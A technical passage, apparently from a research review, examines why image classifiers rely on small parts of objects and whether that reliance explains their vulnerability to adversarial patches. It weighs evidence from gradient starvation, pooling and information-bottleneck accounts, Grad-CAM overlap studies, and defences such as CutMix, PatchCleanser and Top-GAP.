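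To test the idea on photographs, Tachet des Combes and colleagues brightened all the dogs and darkened all the cats in a set of pictures. A network trained on these pictures labelled every altered test picture correctly, but only 43.2% of the unaltered ones, which is worse than guessing. The training pictures still showed whiskers, ears and outlines, but the network either learned almost nothing useful from them or gave more weight to brightness.

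*Gradient Starvation* (2020) extends the theory from features that are more frequent to features that are stronger, meaning roughly that they have a larger effect on the network's output across the training images. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the strengths of two features, with $s_1 > s_2$, and let $z_2^*$ be how strongly the network responds to the weaker feature at the end of training. The paper proves that

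$$\frac{\mathrm{d}z_2^*}{\mathrm{d}s_1^2} < 0,$$

so making the strong feature stronger reduces what the network learns about the weak one. The proof covers two classes, two features that partly occur in the same examples, and a network so wide that its output is nearly a linear function of its weights. A cow's head and body usually appear together, so they meet the condition of shared examples.

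In one of the paper's experiments, a small change in the data triggered the effect. The researchers trained a network to separate two groups of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network used both coordinates and learned a curved boundary. When they shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line just fitted between the groups, the network used the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard methods for preventing overfitting made no difference.

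The same researchers proposed a remedy, which they call spectral decoupling. It penalises large scores directly, in place of the usual penalty on large weights. They tested it on handwritten digits that a network had to sort into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). In training, the colour of a digit usually matched its group, but in the test it usually pointed to the wrong one. Ordinary training gave 23.7% accuracy on the test, and spectral decoupling gave 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained without colour. On blank coloured images, both the ordinary network and the decoupled one scored 9.4%, so both had learned to use colour. The decoupled network had learned the shapes of the digits as well and could use them against a misleading colour. (The researchers did tune the method with access to the test data, so it is fairer to read this as proof that a network can learn both features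 than as a measure of how well the method works in practice.)

They found a similar effect in photographs of faces. A ResNet-50 trained to tell blond from dark hair was right 94.6% of the time overall but only 40.4% on the worst group, blond men, who made up 0.85% of the training pictures. Spectral decoupling raised that figure to 83.2% but lowered overall accuracy by three percentage points. On CIFAR-10, it also raised accuracy under small perturbations of the whole image from 30.1% to 67.7%. None of these experiments measured how much of an object the network uses, and none involved patches.

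A related idea is simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient descent to learn the simplest feature that works. *Gradient Starvation* illustrates it with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network trained on the book can get every move right by following the arrows, so it will probably never learn to play. The paper also cites work in which this bias was extreme and could make networks vulnerable to adversarial attacks. But simplicity bias wouldn't obviously lead a network to rely on an animal's head. The plain, repeated texture of a cow's hide is simpler than the shape of its head, so a network that learned only the simplest feature might well rely on the hide.

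Gradient starvation convincingly explains why a network might neglect a part it could have used, but it applies less well to a varied collection such as ImageNet than to these experiments. The factor $1-p$ is calculated for each picture separately. If a cow's head is behind a fence, a network that relies on heads will have low confidence, and the gradient for the body will be large again. (Training methods that deliberately hide parts of the picture work in the same way.) The network therefore neglects the body only to the extent that the head is nearly always visible. Gradient starvation also doesn't explain why the network relies on the head in particular, since the loss favours whichever part is strongest or most frequent.

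### Parts that separate the classes

A more direct explanation is that a classifier only has to score "cow" higher than the other classes in its set, and a part that cows share with horses helps little with that.

The gradient from a picture of a cow raises the "cow" weight of each feature in the picture in proportion to $1-p$, as before. The gradient from a picture of a horse lowers the "cow" weight of each feature in that picture in proportion to the probability the network wrongly gives to "cow". Suppose the network is at first 50% confident of "cow" for both animals, and a leg feature has an average of 1 in both pictures. The cow picture raises the leg's "cow" weight by 0.5 and the horse picture lowers it by 0.5, so the weight stays the same. A feature for a cow's muzzle, with an average of 1 in the cow picture and 0 in the horse picture, has its "cow" weight raised by 0.5 overall, because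 the horse picture doesn't lower it.

*Extracting Class Activation Maps from Non-Discriminative Features as well* includes a small check of this on a ResNet-50 trained to recognise birds and other objects. Each place in the last grid has 2,048 feature values, and the class "bird" has one weight for each feature. Of the ten features with the largest weights for "bird", eight were also among the ten strongest at a bird's head, but only two were among the ten strongest at its tail.

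This is direct evidence that the final weights favour the head, but it comes from only one comparison of a head with a tail, in one class. The tail's overlap of two features also suggests that the classifier gives the tail some weight, because two random sets of ten out of 2,048 features would share only 0.05 features on average.

The same paper shows a heat map for a picture of a bus that leaves out the bus's upper and front regions. When the researchers mapped the same picture using the weights for "car" and "train", the "car" map highlighted the upper region and the "train" map highlighted the front. They conclude that the classifier ignores these regions for "bus" because it is likely to misclassify them as parts of a car or a train.

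If that is right, changing the competing classes should change the map. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Class Activation Map Generation by Representative Class Selection and Multi-Layer Feature Fusion*, using the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC. They trained a separate network for every pair of classes and measured how well the Grad-CAM map matched the object's true outline, using the same overlap measure as Cai and Abhayaratne.

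The results for cats fit the theory. The map matched the outline best when the other class was a chair (54%), a monitor (54%) or a bottle (53%), and worst when it was a cow (37%), a horse (37%) or a sheep (40%). A network can use any part of a cat to tell it from a chair, but legs and fur are less useful for telling it from a cow. Dogs follow the same pattern, with 51% against bottles and 38% against sheep.

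Similar competing classes sometimes make the map narrower, but not reliably. The maps for horses and cows matched worst when the competing class was a monitor, at 29% and 31%. This may be because monitors are found indoors, so a network can recognise a horse from the field it stands in. For buses, the match fell to 43% when the competing class was a train, as the example of the missing front would suggest, but it was 55% with cars, the best result of any competing class. These figures are only a rough guide to how much of the object a map covers, because a poor match can also mean that the map spills into the background.

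Averaged over the 20 classes, the match was 27% for a single network trained on all of them and 35% for the combined maps of the 19 pairwise networks. Meng and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the need to distinguish each object from all other classes at once, which leaves only a small region for the network to use. *Extracting Class Activation Maps from Non-Discriminative Features as well* makes the opposite claim, that narrow maps are most common when there are few classes. Both could be true, because adding classes leaves fewer parts that are unique to one class but also forces the network to combine more parts to tell all the classes apart. The difference between 27% and 35% doesn't show which claim is right, because an average of 19 maps tends to be broad even if each network uses only a small part of the object.

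Of the proposed causes, only the need to separate classes predicts which part a network will rely on. Nearly all the animals in ImageNet have a torso and many have four legs, so it makes sense that networks give faces high weights. Shared parts are still useful, since legs distinguish a cow from a bus. But the need to separate classes explains only why a network ignores parts that don't help. A zebra's flank identifies it about as well as its head does, so if a network relies on only one of them, that needs another explanation, such as gradient starvation.

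### Averaging or taking the maximum

The network has to reduce each feature's grid of responses to one number before it applies the final weights. Zhou and colleagues argued that the method affects how much of the object a network learns to use. If the network averages the responses, a weak response anywhere lowers the result, so training rewards the network for finding every useful part. If it takes the maximum, only the strongest response affects the result.

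Average pooling over a 14 by 14 grid passes 1/196 of the gradient to each cell. Max pooling passes all of it to the strongest cell and none to the other 195, so the network gets no signal to improve its response to the rest of the animal.

To test the argument, Zhou and colleagues trained two versions of GoogLeNet, one with averaging and one with the maximum, and drew a box around the largest highlighted region in each map. They counted an image as an error if none of the network's five best guesses had both the right class and an accurate box. The error rate was 43.0% with averaging and 45.3% with the maximum. When only the best guess counted, the rates were 56.4% and 57.8%.

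These differences are small, and they don't measure location alone. An image given the wrong class also counts as a location error, and the averaging version named the object wrongly in 13.2% of images when allowed five guesses, against 13.9% for the maximum version. Up to 0.7 of the 2.3 points could therefore come from classification alone. The differences may be small partly because the maximum version takes the maximum of each feature separately. With over a thousand features, one can have its maximum at the head, another at the hoof and a third at the tail, so even this network can collect evidence from all over the animal.

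*Extracting Class Activation Maps from Non-Discriminative Features as well* attributes narrow maps to averaging, which Zhou and colleagues thought would prevent them. It says that features that respond very strongly at the head dominate the average, so the classifier gives them the largest weights. Both claims can be true, because Zhou and colleagues compared averaging with taking the maximum, while this paper compares it with a method that doesn't pool at all. But the paper's explanation is incomplete, because an average also depends on area. Say a head feature has a value of 12 in 10 cells and a body feature has a value of 1 in 120 cells. Both add up to 120, so they have the same average and their weights grow equally fast. Averaging therefore favours the head only if its features are strong enough to make up for its small size.

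GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 both average their last feature grid, yet their maps are often narrow, so the choice of pooling probably has a minor effect on how much of the object a network uses.

### The information bottleneck

The last explanation comes from information theory. The information bottleneck principle holds that a good internal representation $T$ of an image $X$ keeps what is useful for predicting the label $Y$ and discards the rest. In symbols, it minimises

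$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, and $\beta$ sets how much prediction is worth. A choice among 1,000 equally likely classes takes about 10 bits, while an uncompressed photograph of 224 by 224 pixels takes about 1.2 million. If the head already supplies all 10 bits, the body adds nothing to the second term and only increases the first, so the best representation leaves it out.

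Lee, Choi and colleagues applied this idea to the problem of narrow heat maps in 2021. According to *Extracting Class Activation Maps from Non-Discriminative Features as well*, they retrained the classifier without the activation function in its last layer, so that more information from the less distinctive regions could reach the output. Networks that learned to outline objects from the resulting maps scored 68.3% on PASCAL VOC, compared with 63.5% for an earlier method that used ordinary class activation maps.

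That seems to support the theory, but the paper's own method did equally well without retraining the classifier. It sorts the features found on a class's training pictures into 12 groups, which roughly correspond to parts such as heads and legs, and highlights every cell that resembles one of them. Used with the same earlier method, the resulting maps led to a score of 68.6%. They covered 77% of the objects' area, compared with 65% for ordinary maps, and the share of highlighted pixels that lay on the background barely rose.

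So the last grid must have contained features for legs and bodies, whereas a strict bottleneck theory would suggest that the network had already discarded them. If something reduced their influence on the classification, it was the final weights. The weights can't have removed that influence completely, because the method keeps a group only if the classifier gives the class a probability above 90% from the group's average features alone. If groups for legs and bodies passed this test, the classifier could recognise the class from parts that barely appear in its heat map.

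A more basic problem is that the information bottleneck principle limits how much information a representation keeps, but not where in the image that information comes from. Shu (2025) argues in *Spatial Information Bottleneck for Interpretable Image Classification* that this is true of the usual bottleneck objectives and of cross-entropy. Ten bits of information could come from an animal's head, from a little of every part of its body, or from pixels scattered along the image border, like those that Carter and colleagues found were enough for Inception v3 to classify an image. A preference for one compact part would therefore need a separate explanation.

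Shu added two terms that do depend on location to the training loss. One applies to the regions whose pixels most affect the network's output. It rewards the network when pictures that look alike in those regions also have similar patterns of sensitivity there. The other penalises variation in sensitivity across the rest of the picture. Accuracy rose in all 20 combinations of dataset and network, by 0.3 to 2.5 percentage points, though Shu didn't repeat every run and doesn't claim statistical significance. Shu designed the method to reduce reliance on the background, not to make the network use more of the object. Still, the results suggest that ordinary training leaves a lot of freedom in where a network finds evidence, and that one can change the location without losing accuracy.

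### Which causes depend on the size of the object

The effective receptive field is the only one of these causes that has a size in pixels. In VGG-16, the 64-pixel circle covers nearly all of an object 100 pixels wide but only about a third of one 200 pixels wide, so the share of an object that a single feature can cover falls as the object gets larger.

Neither gradient starvation nor pooling predicts that a network will use a smaller share of a larger animal. Gradient starvation depends on how strong and how frequent a feature is, and the features that distinguish a cow from a horse are the same in a close-up as in a distant view. If a cow becomes twice as large in the picture, its head and body grow by the same factor, so average pooling doesn't change the balance between them, and max pooling ignores area. The bottleneck theory could predict a smaller share, because the label needs no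 more than about 10 bits at any object size and a larger object may show more detail. But it would also have to assume that the network takes those bits from as small an area as possible.

Several causes acting together would also make a network rely on part of a large object. Suppose the choice of classes and the loss lead the network to rely on about three local features, and each feature gets half its influence from a circle with a radius of 38 pixels. Three such circles cover at most 34% of a square object 200 pixels wide, but they could cover most of one 100 pixels wide. In that case, the choice of classes and the loss determine which parts count and how many, and the effective receptive field determines how large each part can be.

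One could test this by training networks that differ only in the width of their effective receptive fields, for example by changing how far apart their filters sample the image. If the combined account is right, the sufficient regions of large objects should widen with the fields. If the regions stay the same size, the fields don't limit them.

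## The view that relying on too little of the object is the cause

Even if a network relies mainly on a cow's head, that may not be why a patch can easily fool it. The argument for blaming this reliance is that the label depends on a small region of the object, so whoever controls that region controls the label, and a network that relied on more of the object would be safer.

The claim that the label depends on a small region is only partly true. VGG can classify most ImageNet photographs from about a fifth of the image, but many images contain several regions that would each be enough, and the network may use all of them when they are visible.

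An attacker also doesn't need to cover the region the network relies on. A patch on the cow's head has a large advantage because it hides the head's evidence and can add evidence for another class. But the corner patches that Karmon and colleagues tested changed the label in most attempts without touching the main object. The argument explains those attacks only if a network that relies on a small region also has little total evidence for its label. Relying on a small region doesn't imply a small total. In the four-cell example, the head supplies 12 of the 16 points on the cow's map, and the score would be the same 4.5 if each cell supplied 4.

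In the same example, relying on more of the object could more than double the value an attacker needs at the best position. With the original map, a patch on the head cell must give "soccer ball" a value above 6 to change the label. With 4 points in every cell, a patch on any cell lowers the cow's score to 3.5 and must give "soccer ball" a value above 14. This slightly helps the attacker on the second cell, where the value previously had to be above 17. But a patch that gives "soccer ball" a value of 24 changes the label at every position in both networks, so wider reliance protects the label only if something stops a patch from creating that much evidence.

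### Heat maps of images that resist an attack

The best evidence for the argument is a correlation. In *Attention, Please! Adversarial Defense via Attention Rectification and Preservation* (2018), Wu, Sang and colleagues ran Inception v3 on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and kept the 38,245 that it labelled correctly. For each image they made a Grad-CAM map and measured its overlap with the box around the object (shared area divided by total area). Then they attacked every image. The overlap averaged 0.647 in the 74.1% of images whose label the attack changed, and 0.701 in the other 25.9%.

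The overlap was below 0.5 in 5,857 images. The attack succeeded on 82.8% of these and, by calculation, on about 72.5% of the rest. The success rate was therefore roughly 10 percentage points higher when the map matched poorly, but 83% of the successful attacks were on images with an overlap of at least 0.5.

The attack wasn't a patch. It was a whole-image perturbation called StepLL, which changes every pixel once by the same small amount:

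$$x' = x - \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y_{LL})\big).$$

Here $y_{LL}$ is the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability, and $L(x, y_{LL})$ is the loss for that label, so the step changes the picture to make that label more likely. A single step is a weak attack. When Wu and colleagues applied a second step, the success rate rose to 96.8%, and a third raised it to 98.1%, although by then the changes were easy to see. Hardly any images survive two steps, so the overlap might help to predict only which ones survive the first.

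The confidence results also fit poorly with the argument. Among the images with an overlap below 0.5, the network's original confidence averaged 0.89 where the attack succeeded and 0.79 where it failed. If scarce evidence made these images vulnerable, the attack should have succeeded where the network was less confident. The 2018 paper concludes from these two numbers that images with low overlap tend to have low confidence, while the later journal version, *Attention, Please! Adversarial Defense via Activation Rectification and Preservation*, concludes from the same numbers that they tend to have high confidence. Neither conclusion follows, because both papers leave out the confidence for images with higher overlap.

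Wu and colleagues also found that the map moves further when an attack succeeds. The five strongest of the map's 64 cells before the attack overlapped with the five strongest after it by 0.393 on average in successful attacks and by 0.574 in failed ones. This is weak evidence about causes, because a change of label could itself move the map. A more useful experiment added a term to the attack that pushes the map away from its original place. This lowered the network's accuracy from 3.8% to 3.3% under one three-step attack and from 13.6% to 10.8% under another. Moving the map therefore seems to help the attacker, but only slightly.

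### Misplaced maps and narrow maps

Wu and colleagues calculated the overlap after thresholding each map so that it covered the same area as the object's box. This removes most of the information about how narrow the map is. In the four-cell example, the cow fills all four cells, so its thresholded map does too. The overlap is 1, the maximum, even though the head supplies three quarters of the evidence.

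The overlap measures how much of the map lies outside the box. If the map and the box have equal areas and the map covers a share $r$ of the box, the overlap is $r/(2-r)$. An overlap of 0.647 means the map covers 78.6% of the box, and 0.701 means it covers 82.4%. These percentages are approximate because the average of a ratio isn't the ratio of averages. So in the images that resisted the attack, the map covered about four percentage points more of the box. A network could rely on a muzzle alone and still have a high overlap, as long as its weaker evidence also came from the cow and not from the field.

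The researchers repeated the analysis with LIME, which estimates the importance of image segments by fitting a simple model to the network's outputs. When they kept the eight most important segments of each image, the overlap was 0.413 where the attack succeeded and 0.442 where it failed. With ten segments, it was 0.484 and 0.516. These maps don't have the same area as the box, so they are a partly independent check. The overlap was again lower where the attack succeeded, but the gap was only a little over half as large as in the original analysis.

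### Object size could explain the gap

The overlap also depends on how large the object is. Suppose the box fills a fraction $f$ of the image and the map, which has the same area, lies in a place that has nothing to do with the object. On average the two share a fraction $f^2$ of the image and together cover $2f - f^2$, so the overlap is about

$$\frac{f^2}{2f - f^2} = \frac{f}{2-f}.$$

This value is 0.11 for an object that fills 20% of the image, 0.33 at 50% and 0.67 at 80%. So a map unrelated to a large object can match it about as well as the average map in the study.

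Large objects have a minimum overlap. Two areas that each fill 80% of an image must share at least 60% of it, so their overlap can't be below 0.6. If each area fills a fraction $f$ of the image, the overlap can't be below $2f-1$, which reaches 0.5 when the object fills 75% of the image. The group of 5,857 images with an overlap below 0.5 therefore can't include any object whose box fills more than 75%.

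If images with small objects are also easier to attack, size alone could produce the whole correlation. Suppose 46% of the images show small objects and the rest show large ones. Suppose also that the overlap averages 0.5 for small objects and 0.8 for large ones, whether or not the attack succeeds. If the attack succeeds on 82% of the small objects and 68% of the large ones, the overlap averages about 0.65 in the successful attacks and 0.70 in the failed ones. These averages are very close to the reported figures, even though how well the map fits the object has no effect on the attack here.

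Small objects seem to be easier targets. *OTI* (2026) proposes a measure of how easy an image is to attack, based on texture and the share of the image that the object occupies. Among photographs of harps, for instance, those that resisted an attack typically showed larger harps.

*Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) comes closer to an experiment on size, because it compares two versions of the same photographs. It tested ImageNet classifiers on 1,130 pictures using FGSM, a one-step attack like StepLL, which moves a picture away from its correct label. The classifiers resisted the attack better when the pictures were cropped to the object's box than when they were left whole, although both inputs measured 224 by 224 pixels. The paper attributes this to the full picture having more pixels that hardly matter for the label but that the attacker can still use. Cropping also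 makes the pictures more like the ones in the training set, which may account for part of the difference.

Only a comparison of images with boxes of the same size could separate the two explanations. Wu and colleagues do not make this comparison in either version of their study, so the correlation is weak evidence about misplaced maps and almost no evidence about narrow ones.

### A defence that corrects the heat map

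Changing what a network relies on is a better test than comparing images. Wu and colleagues tried this by adding two terms to the training loss. They meant the first, which they call rectification, to make the map complete. During training, it blanks out every pixel whose value on the map is above the map's average and runs the network on what is left. With $f(x)$ for the network's output and $x^m$ for the blanked picture, the term is

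$$L_r = -\lVert f(x) - f(x^m) \rVert_2,$$

plus the same expression for an attacked copy of the picture. Training makes this as low as possible, so it drives the two outputs apart. The other term, preservation, penalises differences between the maps of the original and the attacked picture.

Rectification doesn't necessarily make a network use more of the object. The two outputs will differ if the map grows to include every useful region, but also if the network stops using whatever lies outside the map. Either way, the term rewards the network for no longer predicting the label when the highlighted region is removed. According to the argument, this dependence on one region is what causes the weakness to patches. The example maps in both papers do come to focus on the object during training, but neither paper measures how much of the object the trained networks use.

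In the 2018 paper, the defence did well on CIFAR-10 only against weak attacks. A network trained with both terms labelled 76.6% of images correctly under StepLL, compared with 66.3% for a network simply trained on StepLL images. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps and keeps the total change to each pixel within $\varepsilon$, reduced accuracy to 7.9% after 5 steps and 0.36% after 20. That test allowed unusually large changes, with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, about three times the usual 8/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. On handwritten digits, a network trained on PGD images with both terms kept 90.1% accuracy after 100 steps, compared with 88.4% for one trained on PGD images without them.

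In the journal version, the researchers added their terms to adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images and is already a fairly strong defence. They tested the result with PGD and CW, an attack that uses a different loss. The table gives the accuracy after 100 steps, with limits of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 16/255 on ImageNet.

| Images | Training | No attack | PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
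| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 83.4% | 44.7% | 35.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, with map terms | 83.6% | 48.5% | 39.6% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial, with map terms | 46.5% | 1.3% | 18.1% |

The gain of nearly four points on CIFAR-10 is respectable, and ordinary accuracy does not fall. An attacker can choose the attack, so the network is only as safe as its worst result. On ImageNet, where objects vary much more in size and position, that result is 1.3%, although the gain against CW looks large. With another form of adversarial training, the map terms raised the worst result from 3.9% to 12.6%.

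It isn't clear that the gains come from a more complete map. Preservation trains the network to treat an attacked picture like the original, which could make it more robust whatever the map covers. And all of these attacks change the whole image, so the gains may not carry over to patches.

### Training on pictures with missing parts

A simpler way to make a network use more of an object is to hide parts of it during training. Hide-and-Seek divides the picture into a grid and hides random squares, while Cutout blanks out a square at a random place. *CutMix* (2019) instead replaces a rectangle of the picture with one from another training picture and mixes the two labels in proportion to area. If a rectangle from a bus picture covers 30% of a cow picture, the target becomes 70% cow and 30% bus. The stated aim of CutMix is to make the classifier use the full object instead of a small distinctive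 part.

Researchers usually check this by testing how accurately the heat map locates the object. On ImageNet, GoogLeNet reached a localisation accuracy of 45.2% when trained with Hide-and-Seek, compared with 43.6% when Zhou and colleagues trained it on complete pictures. CutMix raised a ResNet-50's localisation accuracy from 49.4% to 54.8% on bird photographs, but only from 46.3% to 47.3% on ImageNet, where classification accuracy rose by more, 2.3 points. Localisation scores usually require the right label as well as a good box, so the boxes may not have improved on ImageNet.

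*CutMix* also reports accuracy under FGSM. A ResNet-50 trained with CutMix labelled 31.0% of the attacked ImageNet pictures correctly, while an ordinary one labelled only 8.2% correctly. Comparison with two other training methods, Cutout and Mixup, makes this weaker support for the argument than it first appears. Mixup blends two whole pictures and, according to the paper, makes classifiers focus on smaller regions.

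| Training of ResNet-50 | Localisation accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.3% | 8.2% |
| Mixup | 45.8% | 24.4% |
| Cutout | 46.7% | 11.5% |
| CutMix | 47.3% | 31.0% |

The network trained with Mixup resisted the attack on twice as many pictures as the one trained with Cutout, even though it had the worst localisation of the four. If relying on more of the object protected a network, Cutout should have done better. Mixup and CutMix both train the network on mixed labels and Cutout doesn't, so mixing labels may explain more of the result than hiding parts of the picture does.

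FGSM is also too weak to show that a network is robust. *AugRmixAT* (2022) used a stronger attack, 20-step PGD, on networks trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny pictures in 100 classes. An ordinary network classified 0.55% of the attacked pictures correctly, and a CutMix network 0.12%. On pictures with parts covered up, the CutMix network was right 71.9% of the time and the ordinary one 54.6%. CutMix had taught the network to recognize objects that were partly hidden, but this didn't protect it against a strong attack on the whole image.

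*SaliencyMix* (2020) introduces a version of CutMix that gives 2 points more accuracy under attack, and attributes the gain to "focusing on the overall object rather than a small part". Its only evidence for this comes from FGSM attacks.

CutMix does help against stronger attacks when combined with adversarial training. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) found that CutMix raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a demanding combination of attacks by at least 2.9 points over standard padding and cropping, for every network size tested. But CutMix also makes the training pictures more varied, which reduces overfitting, and this could explain the gain even if the network uses no more of the object than before.

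### Masks that remove the patch

A defence designed specifically against patches provides better evidence. *PatchCleanser* (2021) places blank masks over a picture at fixed positions, chosen so that at least one mask would completely cover any patch up to a stated size. It certifies an image if the classifier gives the correct label under every pair of masks. If an attacker adds a patch to a certified image, the mask that covers the patch removes everything the attacker added, and the classifier then gives the correct label wherever the second mask is placed. A mask that misses the patch may produce a wrong label, but adding the mask that covers the patch restores the correct one. The defence can therefore identify the correct label as the one that no second mask changes.

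With nine masks and patches of up to 3% of the picture, each mask covers about 20%, so a pair can hide up to 40%. A classifier that needs one particular region will fail under some of these pairs. The argument's conclusion is right here, because a network that can use several different parts of an object will get more certificates. *PatchCleanser* reports that training with Cutout raised certified accuracy.

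Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, compared several ways of choosing what to hide during training. They took a ResNet already trained on ImageNet, trained it further on images with two masks, and measured its certified accuracy against patches covering 3% of the image. Certified accuracy was 45.1% with masks at random positions, 46.9% with masks over the region that Grad-CAM rated highest, and 51.6% with masks at the positions that most increased the network's loss, found by testing every pair of positions.

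Hiding the highlighted region in training gave less than a third of the possible gain, and almost none on photographs of house numbers (42.9%, against 42.8% for random masks). If over-reliance on that region were the main problem, hiding it should have removed most of the problem. Saha and colleagues suggest that, besides hiding part of the object, a mask can confuse the classifier with its long straight edges, depending on where they fall. Their method finds nearly the worst pair of masks by choosing one at a time. It reached 51.2% on the ResNet. With 36 smaller masks, it raised a transformer's certified accuracy from 58.1% to 62.3%, while ordinary accuracy fell by about one point.

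The masks delete whatever the patch adds to the image, so these gains show only that the classifier works better when the covered area is missing. Without masks, the misleading evidence from the patch stays in the image. Saha and colleagues didn't attack their classifiers without the defence, so their results don't show that hiding parts in training makes a network harder to fool with a patch.

Recent work on attacks mostly doesn't vary how much of an object a network uses. Kimhi and colleagues moved ready-made patches around each picture, and *OTI* compares pictures with one another. Some work on transformers is closer. *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers* (2023) adds a loss that makes different tokens attend to different places, and *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) found that smoothing the attention weights made a transformer more robust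 to patches. But smoothing the weights doesn't necessarily make the network rely on more of the object, since it can just as easily spread attention to the background.

### A network that uses less of the picture

Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Top-GAP*, found that making a network rely on even less of the object made it more robust to whole-image perturbations. If relying on too little were the cause, this should have made it weaker. Their networks produce a map for each class, often with 56 by 56 cells, and average only the $k$ highest values instead of all 3,136. An extra penalty pushes the rest of the map towards zero. They tried values of $k$ from 64 to 2,048, or about 2% to 65% of the cells.

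On CIFAR-10, an ordinary ResNet-18 got every picture wrong under PGD with a limit of 8/255. The Top-GAP version, without any adversarial training, got 51.7% right after 20 steps of PGD. It also got 95.1% of unattacked pictures right, compared with 94.5% for the ordinary network.

Much of this robustness disappears under closer testing. With 50 steps of PGD instead of 20, accuracy fell to 31.3%, so the shorter attack had stopped too early. An adversarially trained network of the same kind still scored 47.6% after 50 steps. Nieradzik and colleagues also used Square, an attack that tries changes without using the network's gradients, and got 34.3%. They take this as a sign that the robustness is real, and some of it probably is, since the ordinary network scored zero. But Square uses less information about the network than PGD does, so it should be the weaker attack. It lowered accuracy more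 than 20 steps of PGD did, which suggests that the gradients were partly misleading. On ImageNet, with a limit of only 1/255, two Top-GAP networks scored 21.7% and 25.6% under FGSM but 1.0% and 5.9% under 40 steps of PGD.

The narrower region may not explain the improvement either. Top-GAP networks also combine features from several layers, which ordinary networks don't. In a test on bird photographs, an ordinary network had 0% accuracy under PGD, a network with the penalty on the map but no limit of $k$ cells had 6%, and the full method had 11%. The researchers also report only the best-performing value of $k$ for each test, so it is unclear whether robustness rises steadily as the region shrinks.

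Top-GAP also changed which parts of the image the networks relied on. On the bird photographs, the Top-GAP ResNet's map had an overlap of 0.435 with the bird's outline, compared with 0.268 for an ordinary ResNet's Grad-CAM map. The researchers then changed pixels only on the bird or only in the background, each by one brightness level. Attacks on the bird succeeded more often than attacks on the background, by 2.2 percentage points for the ordinary ResNet and 6.5 points for the Top-GAP version. A network can thus use a smaller area while also using less of the background. This fits the data of Wu and colleagues, whose overlap measure also penalises maps in the wrong place, not maps that are too small.

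None of these tests used a patch, and there is reason to expect that a patch would give a different result. Suppose the network's map has 3,136 cells. A large cow gives the class "cow" a value of 1 in 640 of them, and a patch covering 2% of the picture controls 64. If the network averages the whole map, the patch must give "soccer ball" a value of at least 10 in each of its cells to match the cow. If the network averages only the 64 highest values for each class, a value of 1 is enough, because the other 576 cow cells no longer count. Top-GAP could therefore make a network harder to fool with faint changes to the whole picture but much easier to fool with a patch.

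## The view that the cause is how a patch's influence spreads and is summed

A patch that covers only 3% of a picture can decide its label. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) trace this in *PatchGuard* to two properties of ordinary convolutional networks. The networks' receptive fields are so large that most of them include even a small patch, which can therefore affect most cells of the last grid. The networks also average the grid's cells, so a few huge values can outweigh all the others.

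How a patch's influence spreads and is summed does not depend on how much of the object a network uses. If this explanation is right, a network that relies equally on every part of a cow could be as easy to fool with a patch as one that relies on the head.

### How many cells a patch changes

Xiang and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 on 5,000 ImageNet pictures, on ImageNette (ten easy ImageNet classes) and on CIFAR-10. For each picture, they optimised a patch covering 3% of the pixels at five random positions and kept the most successful result. They then defined the prediction of each cell in the last grid as the class whose class activation map had the highest value there.

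| Images | Wrong cells, no patch | Wrong cells, with patch | Increase (points) | Wrong labels, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 59.9% | 84.4% | 24.5 | 99.9% |
| ImageNette | 15.3% | 56.4% | 41.1 | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 27.0% | 67.0% | 40.0 | 95.5% |

The patches changed the predictions of far more than 3% of the cells. The increase equals about 12 of the grid's 49 cells on ImageNet and about 20 on ImageNette. ResNet-50's full receptive field is 483 pixels wide, more than twice the width of a 224-pixel picture, so every cell depends at least slightly on every pixel.

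The size of the cells' values must matter as well as the number of cells that are wrong. On ImageNette, 43.6% of the cells still predicted the right class under attack, but the network got nearly every picture wrong. On ImageNet, most cells are wrong even without a patch, and ResNet-50 still labels about 76% of pictures correctly. Xiang and colleagues plotted the values and found that the patches tended to create extremely large ones for the wrong class.

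The ImageNette figures are also awkward for the view that the network relies on too little of the object. Before the attack, about 85% of the cells predicted the right class, so there was evidence for the true label across most of the grid, and the patch still won. (This doesn't prove that ResNet-50 used the whole object. With such wide receptive fields, many cells can respond to the same head.)

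### Why the patch produces such large features

Yu, Chen and colleagues, in *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, studied the features before the network applies its final weights. They again used ResNet-50, with patches that covered 5% of the picture. The patches were universal, meaning that they work on many pictures and at many positions, like the toaster sticker of Brown and colleagues.

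The norm of a cell's features is the square root of the sum of their squares. Let $R$ be the norm of the largest change that the patch makes in any cell, divided by the average norm of a cell in the clean picture. On average, $R$ was about 1.05 near the start of the network. It rose to 1.80 and then 2.98 in the middle, and to 3.39 in the last grid, where the change at the patch's own position was more than three times as large as a typical cell's features, measured by norm.

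Yu and colleagues explain this by the effective receptive field, which is so small that the patch hardly changes most cells. Because the network averages all the cells, the few that do change must change a lot. Let $T_{ij}$ be the strength of the patch's influence on cell $(i,j)$, and $Z$ the number of cells. A successful attack then needs roughly

$$R > \frac{Z}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{\max_{i,j} T_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} T_{ij}}.$$

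The right-hand side would be 0.71 if the influence were equal in all 49 cells, and about 35 if it all fell on a single cell. For the effective field measured in ResNet-50, it is 2.2, and $R$ was above this in 99.2% of the pictures tested. This is an estimate, because the $\sqrt{2}$ assumes that the patch's features point in the best direction for the attacker, and the formula also assumes that the clean features match the true class's weights perfectly, which real features don't.

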